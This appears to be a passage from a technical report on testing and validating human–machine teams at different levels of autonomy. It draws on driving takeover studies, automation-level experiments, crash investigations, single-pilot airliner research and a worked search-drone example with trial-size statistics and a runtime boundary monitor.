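A neural network may have no readable list of contacts or intentions, but Hobbs and colleagues fitted a statistical model that used a network's internal signals to predict how well it would perform. During a satellite flight, the predicted performance began to fall after about 900 seconds, and the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds, when it turned to avoid the Sun. This is only one flight, but testers could record such a forecast and ask the operator at the same moment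 whether they expect performance to fall.

Questionnaires are cheaper than these methods, and they are useful for measuring workload and trust, which logs do not record directly. But people cannot report a misunderstanding they are unaware of. In the example, the operator has followed the lane counter carefully and would probably report understanding the mission well. People also remember a mission differently once they know how it ended. Testers learn more from a questionnaire if they compare it with the answers given during the freezes, because the comparison can reveal operators who are confident but wrong and so have little reason to check their understanding.

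### How quickly people take over

Most measurements of handovers come from driving. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to take control from an automated car when there was no urgency. Reading a newspaper before a request made drivers' responses slower and more varied than monitoring the car did. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, even though requests came every 30 to 45 seconds and drivers probably expected them. Stanton urged designers to allow for the whole range instead of the average.

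Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it partly reflects drivers using the time they had. In studies that compared a long time allowance with a short one, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average with the long one. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds.

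The slowest responses matter most for safety, but averages give little information about them. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread. They also note that some drivers never responded and that researchers left these drivers out of the averages. In 486 of the 520 results, the car asked the driver to take over, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues caution against using their results to set a safe time limit.

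*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a later review of 100 articles, reports that takeover times are typically right-skewed, with most short but a substantial minority much longer. Times measured in real cars can also differ considerably from those in simulators. Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed time limit suits every driver and situation, and propose that the car predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer. A very early request can also do harm, because drivers may take it for a false alarm.

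Some cars give drivers far less time to take over than the experiments do. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, published in September 2025, describes tests in which two real vehicles issued a takeover request about half a second before they left their lane. Drivers who respond quickly may still not respond well. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake but did nothing else to avoid a collision.

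These times do not transfer directly to the search operator, who has to judge a request instead of steering a car. But if the operator's answer times are similarly skewed, many answers can miss the deadline even when the average is well below it. Suppose the times follow a lognormal curve, meaning their natural logarithms form a bell curve, with a median of 8 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithms. The average answer then takes about 9 seconds, less than half the 20-second limit, but about 33 answers in 1,000 exceed the limit.

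To cut late answers to one in 1,000, the designers would need to give the operator about 38 seconds. With a link delay of six seconds each way, the software would wait 50 seconds, during which the aircraft flies 1.5 kilometres. The designers could instead allow more time only when the operator is on the radio, which is a simple version of what Liang and colleagues propose. These figures are invented, but testers can replace them with measured ones. Testers should report the slowest answers separately and count it as a failure when an operator never answers.

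### How many trials

The search team may give at most one bad answer in 1,000 requests. Suppose that its true failure rate is exactly at this limit and that requests are independent, so one result says nothing about the next. The chance that *n* requests pass without a failure is then 0.999ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence need this chance to be no more than 5 per cent, so that a team at or beyond the limit would rarely get through by luck:

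0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ 2,995.

At two requests per mission, that is 1,498 missions, or about 749 hours of flying, with no bad answers. If one bad answer occurs, testers need about 4,740 requests in total to support the same claim.

Good teams can easily fail this trial. A team with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 requests without a failure, and even a team that fails once in 10,000 requests has only a 74 per cent chance. Testers can reject a bad design with a much smaller trial than they need to confirm a good one. If 33 answers in 1,000 are late, 100 independent requests have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one late answer.

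The calculation also assumes that one operator's answers are no more alike than answers from different people. In practice, someone who misreads a display once will probably misread it again. Statisticians measure this likeness with a within-person correlation, *r*. It is 0 if knowing who answered says nothing about the result, and 1 if each person always succeeds or always fails. If each operator answers *m* requests, the number of independent requests that would give about the same information is

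effective number ≈ total number ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*).

Suppose 50 operators answer 60 requests each and *r* is 0.1. The divisor is 1 + 59 × 0.1 = 6.9, so the 3,000 requests provide only as much information as about 435 independent ones. If none fails, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.7 per cent, which is seven times the limit.

| Operators | Requests each | Hours of flying | Effective number | Upper bound on the failure rate if none fails |
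|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 750 | 435 | 0.7% |
| 50 | 600 | 7,500 | 493 | 0.6% |
| 345 | 60 | 5,175 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,648 | 2 | 824 | 2,996 | 0.1% |

Having 50 operators fly ten times as much hardly helps, because the effective number of missions can never exceed 50 ÷ 0.1 = 500, however many they fly. Recruiting 1,648 people for one mission each would take far less flying, but all of them would need training, and the trial would not show how operators behave after months in the job.

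These figures are approximations, because the formula describes the precision of an average and is less accurate when failures are very rare. Testers also cannot estimate *r* from a trial without failures, because every answer is the same. They have to take a value from earlier trials and repeat the calculation with several others. Even if *r* were only 0.01, the 3,000 requests from 50 operators would support a limit of about 0.16 per cent, which still does not meet the requirement.

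Few projects could run a trial large enough to prove the one-in-1,000 claim by itself. A smaller trial can measure the conditions that drive the failure rate, such as how often a busy operator answers badly. Testers can then combine that rate with records of how often requests reach busy operators, as in the squall calculation at the start. The estimate is only as good as those records, but it does not require thousands of flawless answers.

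### Whether the team beats its better half

A trial also needs a baseline for the team's performance, and designers naturally choose a person working without the machine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

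Hedges' *g* expresses each difference in standard deviations of the results. It was 0.64 for teams against people alone and −0.23 for teams against the better of the person or the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the second comparison, teams gained 0.46 where the person was better alone and lost 0.54 where the AI was. One plausible reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine.

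More recent AI has not changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update by the same research group, found that teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, from 1,955 results) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35, from the 171 results that also tested the AI by itself). Results varied greatly between experiments, so neither average predicts how a particular team will do. Liu and colleagues' review of 52 health care studies, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, likewise found that teams outperformed both the clinician and the AI less often than expected.

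The design of the experiments may explain part of the loss. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most experiments overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their decisions had been right. Teams did somewhat better in the experiments that gave this feedback. Explanations from the AI were associated with a gain when people also received feedback, and with a loss when they did not. Because the experiments also differed in other ways, these results suggest but do not establish that feedback caused the differences.

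For the search mission, testers should have the operator alone, the software alone and the team judge the same departures. Suppose the operator is right about 90 per cent of them, the software about 95 per cent and the team about 93 per cent. The team does better than the operator alone, but the software would make fewer mistakes if it did not need the operator's approval. The team may still be the safer choice if the software's mistakes send the aircraft among helicopters and the team's mistakes only delay a search. Testers therefore need to report the kinds of mistake as well as their number.

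### What trials miss

Something usually happens in a trial, but an operator in service may go for months without seeing a real raft. Norman Mackworth showed in the 1940s that people watching for rare signals began to miss more of them within half an hour. People miss rare targets more often even in short tasks. When Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images for a target, they missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. A trial with a raft in every second mission will therefore probably overestimate how well operators spot rafts at sea.

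Short trials also end before operators come to rely on the machine more, as the search operators did when they stopped opening the map. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that researchers in that field also usually measured short-term task performance rather than outcomes for patients or the health system. Testers can bring the same operators back after one, three and six months. They should also keep feedback close to what operators would get in service. Trial staff can tell operators after each mission which objects were rafts, but in service an operator who refuses to let the aircraft follow an object may never find out what it was.

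Participants also know that they are being tested. Someone who expects a trick will check the map more often than usual, and Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request to take over. But people can also respond more slowly in a simulator because a collision there hurts nobody. Testers therefore cannot assume that trials always overstate performance, or correct all the results by the same amount.

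Long, uneventful sessions make the test less obvious. Testers can also plant events in ordinary work, as airports do when their X-ray machines add fake weapons to images of real luggage. A search team could add simulated rafts to the camera feed during routine flights. The software would have to remove them as soon as a real contact appeared, so that the test did not delay a rescue.

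## How the level of autonomy changes what must be shown

Simulated rafts in the camera feed would show whether operators still pay attention, but how much their attention matters depends on the level of autonomy. If the aircraft needs approval before it acts, an inattentive operator delays the search. If it acts unless an operator objects, an inattentive operator fails to stop a bad decision. If nobody is supposed to be watching, the software must make the right decisions without relying on an operator to catch its errors.

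Engineers sometimes claim that intermediate levels of autonomy are the hardest to validate. There are good arguments for and against this, but they are based on different kinds of work.

### Counting the handovers

The authority table for the search mission has six functions. Suppose that either the operator or the aircraft can hold each function, and that any function can pass to the other side at any time. There are then 2⁶ = 64 arrangements, each allowing six handovers of a single function, for a total of 64 × 6 = 384 handovers. If the operator or the aircraft always performs every function, there is only one arrangement and no handover.

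Testers cannot test the handover of each function just once in each direction, because the result may depend on who controls the other five. For example, an operator can safely take control of the camera while the aircraft searches its own area, but doing so while the aircraft follows a raft outside that area caused the fault that model checking found earlier. Testing all 384 handovers with 30 operators each would take 11,520 runs, even without varying the weather or the workload.

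Real designs allow far fewer handovers than this. If the operator always identifies contacts and handles departures from the area, and the aircraft always controls its speed, only three functions can move between them. That leaves eight arrangements and 24 handovers. Each function that the designers fix halves the number of arrangements, so part of the difficulty comes from their choices rather than from intermediate autonomy itself.

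Intermediate levels still have the disadvantage described earlier, that designers need safety credit for the operator's actions and have little experience to support it.

### What the machine must handle alone

The Department of Defense names the operator's absence from continuous control as a key challenge in testing autonomous systems. In a traditional system, a person notices when conditions change and adjusts the equipment. An autonomous system has to do both itself, so testers must check that it can across the whole range of conditions it may face. The department adds that responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

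Six of the ten factors chosen for the search mission describe the surroundings and the equipment. Each has four possible values, so together they form 4,096 combinations. Suppose the software can handle 4,000 of them. If an operator is available, testers have to show that the software detects the other 96 and alerts the operator in time, and that operators can then handle them. Without an operator, testers have to show that the software can handle those 96 itself or avoid them safely. These are probably the rarest and strangest combinations, the ones testers have the least evidence about.

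A supervising operator also lowers the standard that the machine has to meet. Suppose the aircraft decides on departures itself but the operator may veto them. If one departure in 100 is wrong and operators stop nine wrong departures in ten, one in 1,000 gets through. Under the same assumptions as the earlier calculation of trial size, 299 flawless departures would support the aircraft's error rate with 95 per cent confidence, and 29 successful vetoes in a row would support the operators' veto rate. An aircraft that decided alone would need 2,995 flawless departures to support the same overall error rate of one in 1,000. By this count, the intermediate arrangement needs about a ninth of the trials.

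The saving is real only if operators still stop nine in ten wrong departures after months of watching good ones. If they stop only half, the team lets through one wrong departure in 200, five times the limit. The calculation also assumes that operators never veto a good departure, and that the errors they see in trials are as hard to spot as those in service.

The claim about intermediate levels is therefore right if testers count handovers and assumptions about people, but wrong if they count the conditions the machine must handle and the reliability it must show by itself. Neither count includes how well people perform at each level, which researchers have studied for three decades.

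### Experiments on levels of automation

Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people choose routes for a car with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions based on stored rules. The study compared five levels of automation, from no help to the program deciding alone. The researchers then made the program fail. People who had worked under full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide. Both effects were smaller among people who had kept part of the decision, which led the researchers to favour intermediate levels.

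Endsley and Kaber (1999) gave 30 participants a simulated control task and divided four jobs between person and computer: watching the display, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. While the computer worked, people benefited most from having it carry out the chosen action, but those it had relieved of this job recovered worse when it failed. Performance was also worse when person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone. An intermediate level of autonomy may therefore help or hurt, depending on which job the two share.

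*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) describes a later experiment involving weapons. In the partly automated condition, a computer found and identified the target while the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots answered a monitoring task faster in this condition than under full automation. This supports keeping the pilot involved, although a quick response to a monitoring task is only indirect evidence of good judgement about when to fire.

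Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, which rises as the machine does more of a stage or takes over later stages. They used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure whether performance rose or fell with that rank.

| Measure | Average tau as automation increased | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
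| Routine performance | 0.51 | Better |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | −0.34 | Worse |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | Worse |
| Workload | −0.24 | Lower, though just short of statistical significance |

The losses were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because more automation means a greater loss when it fails, as a taller tree falls further. A trial in which the machine never fails will therefore favour the highest level of automation.

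Critics doubt that the pattern holds for skilled people. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. One of the four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. An experiment with air traffic controllers found no effect on any measure. One with airline pilots found a benefit, but it contributed a result only for routine performance.

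Jamieson and Skraaning also ran an experiment in which licensed nuclear operators used four levels of automated procedures in a full simulator of a plant's control room. Neither the operators' performance nor their workload followed the level of automation, and their situation awareness improved as automation increased, which is the opposite of the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning think the scales may predict how students handle simple laboratory tasks after a few hours' training, but not how professionals handle complex work.

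Wickens (2017) defended the trade-off in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that simplifying or elaborating the model could answer some of the doubts about its use in design. After the nuclear experiment appeared in full, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) objected in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that it had not tested what happens when automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning's summary of their results indeed has no figure for operators who return to manual work. Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the ten-level scale, was more sceptical. In comments quoted by EE World, he doubted that anyone could make a science of dividing functions between people and machines, and expected design to remain a matter of experience and trial and error.

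The nuclear experiment is good evidence that more automation need not reduce trained operators' awareness. It doesn't show how well they recover from a failure, which is where intermediate levels are supposed to help. A project can't rely on the general literature for either question. It has to test both by making its own machine fail while its own trained operators are working with it, at each level of autonomy it is considering.

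### Losing attention at the wheel

Cars provide the most experience of people supervising a machine that usually works, which is the driver's job at SAE level 2. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when the automation was on, but their mental workload did not differ significantly from that of ordinary driving.

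The workload result is an average over studies that disagreed. Some found supervising easier than driving, and others found it harder, perhaps because watching a machine for a long time is tiring. The average does not show that workload stays the same for every driver, but it does suggest that a workload questionnaire is a poor substitute for recording where drivers look.

Attention can also decline with experience. Reagan and colleagues (2021) followed 20 drivers for four weeks as they used cars with partial automation. Drivers whose cars could both steer and control their speed showed more signs of disengagement as the month went on, such as taking both hands off the wheel or using a phone. A trial lasting an afternoon would have recorded only their early, careful behaviour.

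On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber intended the car to drive itself eventually, but an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if needed, so the employee's task was much like a level 2 driver's. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly. Once it detected the emergency, it delayed hard braking for a second, because the developers wanted to avoid braking for false alarms and relied on the operator to act. The operator had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

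The safety board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Either the software's one-second delay in braking or the operator's lapse might have been harmless without the other. Uber needed evidence about operators' attention before relying on them to compensate for the delay, and cameras facing the operator could have supplied it.

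Investigations of cars in private hands show similar lapses on a larger scale. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It sorted 467 of them into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
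- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering without meaning to.

The last group looks like mode confusion, because a driver who does not know the steering is off has no reason to steer. For 109 of the frontal collisions, investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of these, it had been visible for at least five seconds, so inattention was more of a problem than slow reactions. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen driver warnings, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate.

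These records show what kinds of failure occur, but not how often. Tesla received data mainly from severe crashes, such as those in which an airbag inflated. NHTSA estimated that airbags inflate in about 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. To calculate a rate, investigators would also need the distance driven with the system on, in comparable traffic. Manufacturers could produce much better evidence from supervised driving if they recorded that distance and where the driver was looking, since data from millions of trips would show how attention changes over months.

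### Cars that hand control back

At level 3 (conditional automation), validation must show that the car detects its own limits early enough for even a driver who is slow to respond to take over, rather than that the driver is paying attention.

Drivers have had few chances to use cars with level 3 systems. Mercedes-Benz began selling them in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed in 2024. In December 2025 China approved two models for limited use, one of them at up to 50 kilometres an hour in congested traffic. In January 2026 the German press reported that Mercedes-Benz was leaving its system out of the revised S-Class for the time being because demand was low and costs were high.

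Research is scarce for the same reason. Vasta and Biondi's search found only one experiment on real roads that compared level 3 with manual driving, and they excluded level 3 from their analysis. Approval under UN Regulation 157 does not supply the missing evidence, because the regulation's reference driver is a standard only for the car's own driving.

Level 3 could nevertheless produce unusually clear evidence, because every request for the driver to take over leaves a record. A manufacturer could report how often the car made these requests, how long each driver took to respond, what the driver did next and how the car behaved if nobody responded. Crash data alone would take much longer to become informative, because a few thousand cars in slow traffic have few serious crashes. The records should also include cases where the car should have requested a takeover but did not. The car cannot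 log these itself, so somebody has to look for them in recordings of near misses and sudden braking.

### Driverless services

At level 4, with nobody behind the wheel, a company has to show that its cars can handle or safely avoid everything they meet within set limits. It also owns the whole fleet, so it can count every mile and every crash. Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at the driverless taxi company Waymo, compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes in which someone was seriously injured or killed. Few such crashes occurred, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to nearly 100 per cent.

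This is stronger evidence of safety than either lower level has produced. The researchers work for the company, but US rules require it to report crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check much of the count. The comparison with human drivers is harder to check, because people do not report every minor crash and they drive on different streets and at different times than the company's cars. The result applies only to the cities, speeds and weather in which the cars drove, and to the software they used at the time.

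Deaths are too rare for the same method to work. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than American drivers' 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about 0.6 deaths would be expected over the distance in Waymo's study, so even no deaths would have shown little.

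A system with a low crash rate can also fail in situations that a person would have handled. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi braked but hit her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a sensible default after most collisions, and the software had not determined that someone was under the car. A driver who knew that would have stayed still.

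Driverless services may still depend on remote staff. Waymo's cars sometimes send them requests for advice. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many cars requested confirmation of what to do at about the same time. According to the company, the requests formed a backlog, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. Like the squall in the search mission, the power cut produced both the need for help and the shortage of it. A test of one car with one helper could not have revealed this problem, so the company would have had to simulate a whole fleet in the same blackout.

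### An airliner with one pilot asleep

In aviation, a regulator has asked for proof before allowing a person to step back from the controls. European rules already let one airline pilot nap for up to 45 minutes during cruise, with 20 minutes afterwards to wake up fully. Manufacturers proposed letting one pilot sleep longer on long flights while the other flew the cruise with the autopilot engaged, so that airlines would need fewer pilots.

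The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether flying with one pilot at the controls while the other rests would be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) compares the two arrangements in many situations, including bad weather, smoke and a sick passenger. It draws on research literature, interviews with industry, a large survey and flight simulator experiments. EASA's contractors studied fatigue, boredom and waking in an Airbus A320 simulator, and tested normal flight and failures in an A350 simulator in September 2024. A rest period in the experiments lasted 150 minutes, including the time to wake up and receive a briefing.

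The study found that a second pilot does several jobs that people hardly notice, such as detecting when a colleague is ill. In an earlier simulation study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to detect this. Cameras and heart monitors were not accurate enough to match them, especially when the illness only partly impaired the pilot. Software could watch for illogical commands, but a healthy pilot may give no commands for a long time during a quiet cruise.

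Waking the resting pilot does not immediately restore a two-person crew. Earlier research found that grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. The experimental procedure barred the woken pilot from acting or taking part in decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants in the experiments on failures found this rule hard to follow. Several thought a fixed wait was unrealistic, particularly for a captain who wakes to an emergency. Letting pilots decide for themselves when to resume their duties would not solve the problem, because they misjudge how well they have recovered.

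The second pilot also checks the first one's decisions. In one simulated medical emergency, the pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew noticed the mistake only when the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Pilots who called their colleague back early, before the medical problem grew, had a lower workload than those who waited. Toilet breaks were also a problem, because healthy pilots take one a little more than every two hours on average, and the rest period was longer than that.

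In the A320 simulator, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one member had been resting, and the researchers saw no effect of grogginess on performance. But few crews took part, and some reported difficulty working together again after the interruption. With an experiment this small, it is easier to find problems than to show that two arrangements are equally safe.

In June 2025 EASA concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate equal safety with current cockpits, which does not mean that the proposal is known to be dangerous. Rutten and colleagues could not estimate how well some of the proposed aids would work, because manufacturers had not given them the details. A manufacturer that shared the design and tested it with enough crews might reach a different result. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025), EASA wants more research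 and new technology before it recommends going ahead.

The agency next plans to introduce new aids, such as systems that monitor the crew's alertness, in aircraft that still have two pilots at the controls. If an aid fails to detect that one pilot is ill, the other will notice. Airlines can thus collect data on the new equipment without relying on it, which makes this step a useful model for other fields. These flights will not show how well a lone pilot uses the aids, so simulator trials with one pilot will still be needed.

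### Testing each kind of involvement

When the human is out of the loop, the Department of Defense advises testers to check that the machine works reliably, stays within the intent of its orders and decides accurately without help. The department expects these tests to need more realistic and changeable settings than tests with an operator, for which simulated or controlled settings are often suitable.

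One aircraft may need all three kinds of test. Testers can use bad requests and poor routes to test the search operator. But the aircraft must get home alone when the link fails, so testers should also cut the link at random moments, with the aircraft in many positions and carrying different amounts of fuel, and check the whole flight back.

Even an operator who is present and connected may contribute little. The department gives the example of missile defence, where a person can have too little time to apply any judgement. Testers can measure the operators' contribution by comparing how often they approve good and bad proposals. If they approve 99 per cent of the good ones and 97 per cent of the bad ones, their review stops very few bad proposals, and the safety argument should not rely on it.

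### What each level requires

The table brings these requirements together. Its last row applies to most real systems, since few have the same level of autonomy throughout.

| Arrangement | What testers must show | Best evidence | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine proposes and the operator approves | Operators refuse bad proposals and approve good ones in time | Trials with planted bad proposals, under realistic workload | Too few bad proposals, so that approval becomes a habit |
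| The machine acts while the operator supervises, as at SAE level 2 | Operators still notice and correct errors after long uneventful periods | Records of attention over months, with planted faults | Short trials, and no count of the distance driven with the system on |
| The machine acts and calls the operator when needed, as at SAE level 3 or with one pilot asleep | The machine recognises its limits early, operators recover in time, and the machine stays safe if nobody answers | A record of every request, response and result in service | Few systems in use, and requests that the machine should have made but did not |
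| The machine acts alone within set limits, as at SAE level 4 | It handles or safely avoids every condition within the limits, even when remote help is slow | Complete fleet records of distance and crashes, compared with similar human driving | Too few miles to measure deaths, and events that affect the whole fleet at once |
| Different functions have different levels | Each function meets its own requirements, and the combinations and handovers are safe | Analysis of unsafe handovers, followed by trials of the worst combinations | Separate tests of each function, and operators who lose track of who decides what |

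### Choosing a level for each function

A lower level of autonomy makes sense when the operator has information that the software lacks and enough time to use it. Trials should also show that operators use this information to refuse bad proposals. Without these conditions, asking the operator for approval adds delay and a false sense of safety.

Designers should consider a higher level of autonomy when decisions are needed faster than a person can make them, or when operators rarely improve on the machine's choice. The machine then needs a safe default, such as staying inside its operating area, and designers need evidence that it detects when to use that default. Good average performance is not enough if the machine's rare errors are much worse than the operator's.

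Supervising a machine that almost never fails requires sustained attention, which people find hard to give. Designers should therefore be particularly cautious about treating supervision as a compromise between approval and full autonomy. If they cannot measure the operator's attention in service, they should either give the operator regular decisions that matter or build the machine to be safe without supervision.

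When the evidence for a higher level of autonomy is incomplete, the software can make decisions without acting on them while the operator keeps control. In the search mission, the software could record whether it would have left the area at each request, and testers could compare its choices with the operator's. Someone who knows the outcome has to judge the disagreements, because either choice may be wrong. This gives evidence about the software's decisions, but not about how operators will behave once it takes over.

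Mixed levels suit a mission whose functions differ in these respects, as long as the designers keep the number of movable functions small. An operator who may change the level during a mission must also foresee when closer control will be needed. *Situation awareness training as a prerequisite for handling complexity in Human-autonomy teaming* proposes an experiment to test whether training people to predict changes in their surroundings helps them foresee this, but reports no results.

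For the search aircraft, these rules favour leaving departures from the search area to the operator, who hears about helicopters and survivors by radio. The aircraft should return home on its own when it reaches its fuel reserve, because it can't wait indefinitely for an operator to answer. The choice is less clear for routes inside the area. The operator may veto them at any time, but a poor route there usually delays the search by minutes and doesn't lead to deaths. The designers could therefore claim no safety credit for the veto and ask the operator to decide only which lanes to drop when a squall blocks some of them.

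## Making the case for use and keeping it valid in service

After designers choose a level of autonomy for each function, someone must decide whether the team may go to sea. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides the work leading to this decision into three roles. Testers produce data on how a system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluators judge those data against stated criteria. An authority, usually from outside the test organisation, then weighs that judgement alongside operational need, cost and schedule.

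For the search mission, that authority might be the head of the coastguard, who has not watched the trials and needs to know why the results justify using the aircraft. An assurance case is a written argument that links the evidence to the claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The Department of Defense advises engineers to break a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. They should also write down whatever might defeat a claim and answer it.

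### A case for the search team

No affordable trial could show that the team gives at most one bad answer in 1,000 requests. The engineers therefore make a narrower claim for the first season:

> In daylight, in winds of up to 20 metres per second, with a link delay of at most six seconds each way and a lifeboat searching the same area, the aircraft will not cross the eastern edge. Operators will give a bad answer to at most one in 50 requests to leave by the other edges.

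The lifeboat makes one in 50 tolerable, because with it a bad answer usually delays the search without ending it. The helicopters fly beyond the eastern edge, so the engineers claim no credit for the operator there. The aircraft never requests a departure to the east, and it reports any object drifting that way to the coastguard. The evidence, again invented, comes from three sources.

| Source | Result | What it supports |
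|---|---|---|
| Analysis | A search for unsafe handovers, followed by model checking, finds no remaining way for an approval to send the aircraft east | The design contains no known path to the helicopters |
| Simulation | The aircraft never crosses the eastern edge in 20,000 missions with a simulated operator who approves everything | The limit does not depend on the operator |
| Trials | 60 operators answer ten requests each on the full console and give two bad answers | The rate of bad answers is below about 1.5 per cent, after allowing for likeness between one person's answers |

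The argument explains why these results support the claim. The aircraft stays west of the eastern edge because a monitor stops it from crossing, whatever the operator does, and the simulations included the strongest permitted wind. Operators in the trial stayed within the 2 per cent allowed. Operators in service will do about as well because they have the same training and console and receive similar requests.

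The engineers can defend this argument against the objection that the squall makes requests arrive when operators are busy. In the earlier example, busy operators gave a bad answer to one request in 50, so even if every request reached a busy operator, the team would only just reach the limit.

The trial was too short to show how operators' reliance on the system changes over time. Each participant spent one day in it, but operators in service may stop opening the map after a few months. The weakest assumption in the case for use is therefore that an operator in the sixth month behaves like a participant in the trial.

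The head of the coastguard could miss this by reading only the claim and the table, since both are clear and the results are good. Richard and colleagues write that claims and evidence without a sound argument between them create "the appearance of assurance". They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight assumptions that established methods make about the system under test, including that its behaviour is repeatable and that evidence about it stays current. They argue that agentic AI, which pursues goals by choosing its own steps and tools, weakens all eight.

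The paper's conclusion rests on how such systems work rather than on operational tests, and many of the remedies it discusses have not yet been validated in command and control. It also leaves out methods for showing that a person can supervise such a system, which it calls the largest gap. The paper is a good reason to examine the argument in every case, but it does not supply the missing evidence about the search operators.

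### Stopping the aircraft at a limit

The claim about the eastern edge depends on runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor can override the main software. In the search aircraft it works in four steps:

1. A monitor reads the aircraft's position, speed and heading from its own satellite receiver, so that a fault in the route software cannot mislead it.
2. It compares these readings with a limit that lies some distance inside the edge.
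3. If the aircraft reaches the limit while heading for the edge, a switch disconnects the route software from the controls.
4. A short program turns the aircraft west and circles it inside the area. The screen shows what has happened, and the route software regains control only when the operator restores it.

The limit has to lie inside the edge because an aircraft cannot turn on the spot. Suppose it flies straight at the edge at an airspeed of 30 metres per second, with a wind of 10 metres per second behind it. In the two seconds needed to detect the problem and bank, it covers 80 metres. A turn at 30 degrees of bank takes it another 160 metres towards the edge, and the wind adds about 80 more. Allowing 20 metres for position error, the limit has to be about 340 metres inside the edge.

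A limit of 400 metres would be too short in a wind of 20 metres per second, because the same calculation then gives about 450 metres and the aircraft would cross the edge. The engineers therefore set the limit at 500 metres and forbid flights in stronger winds. The search lanes run east to west, so the aircraft must end each one 500 metres early and cover the remaining strip with its camera.

This example has one boundary and few variables. The Department of Defense warns that defining a safe boundary is hard when many quantities matter at once, and that the monitor adds more software to verify. The behaviour chosen as safe can also be unsafe in some conditions, as circling can be inside a squall.

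### What a monitor cannot check

A monitor can check anything that the aircraft measures and that engineers can write as a limit. For example, it can detect when the aircraft leaves the area, flies too low, uses too much fuel or acts on an expired approval.

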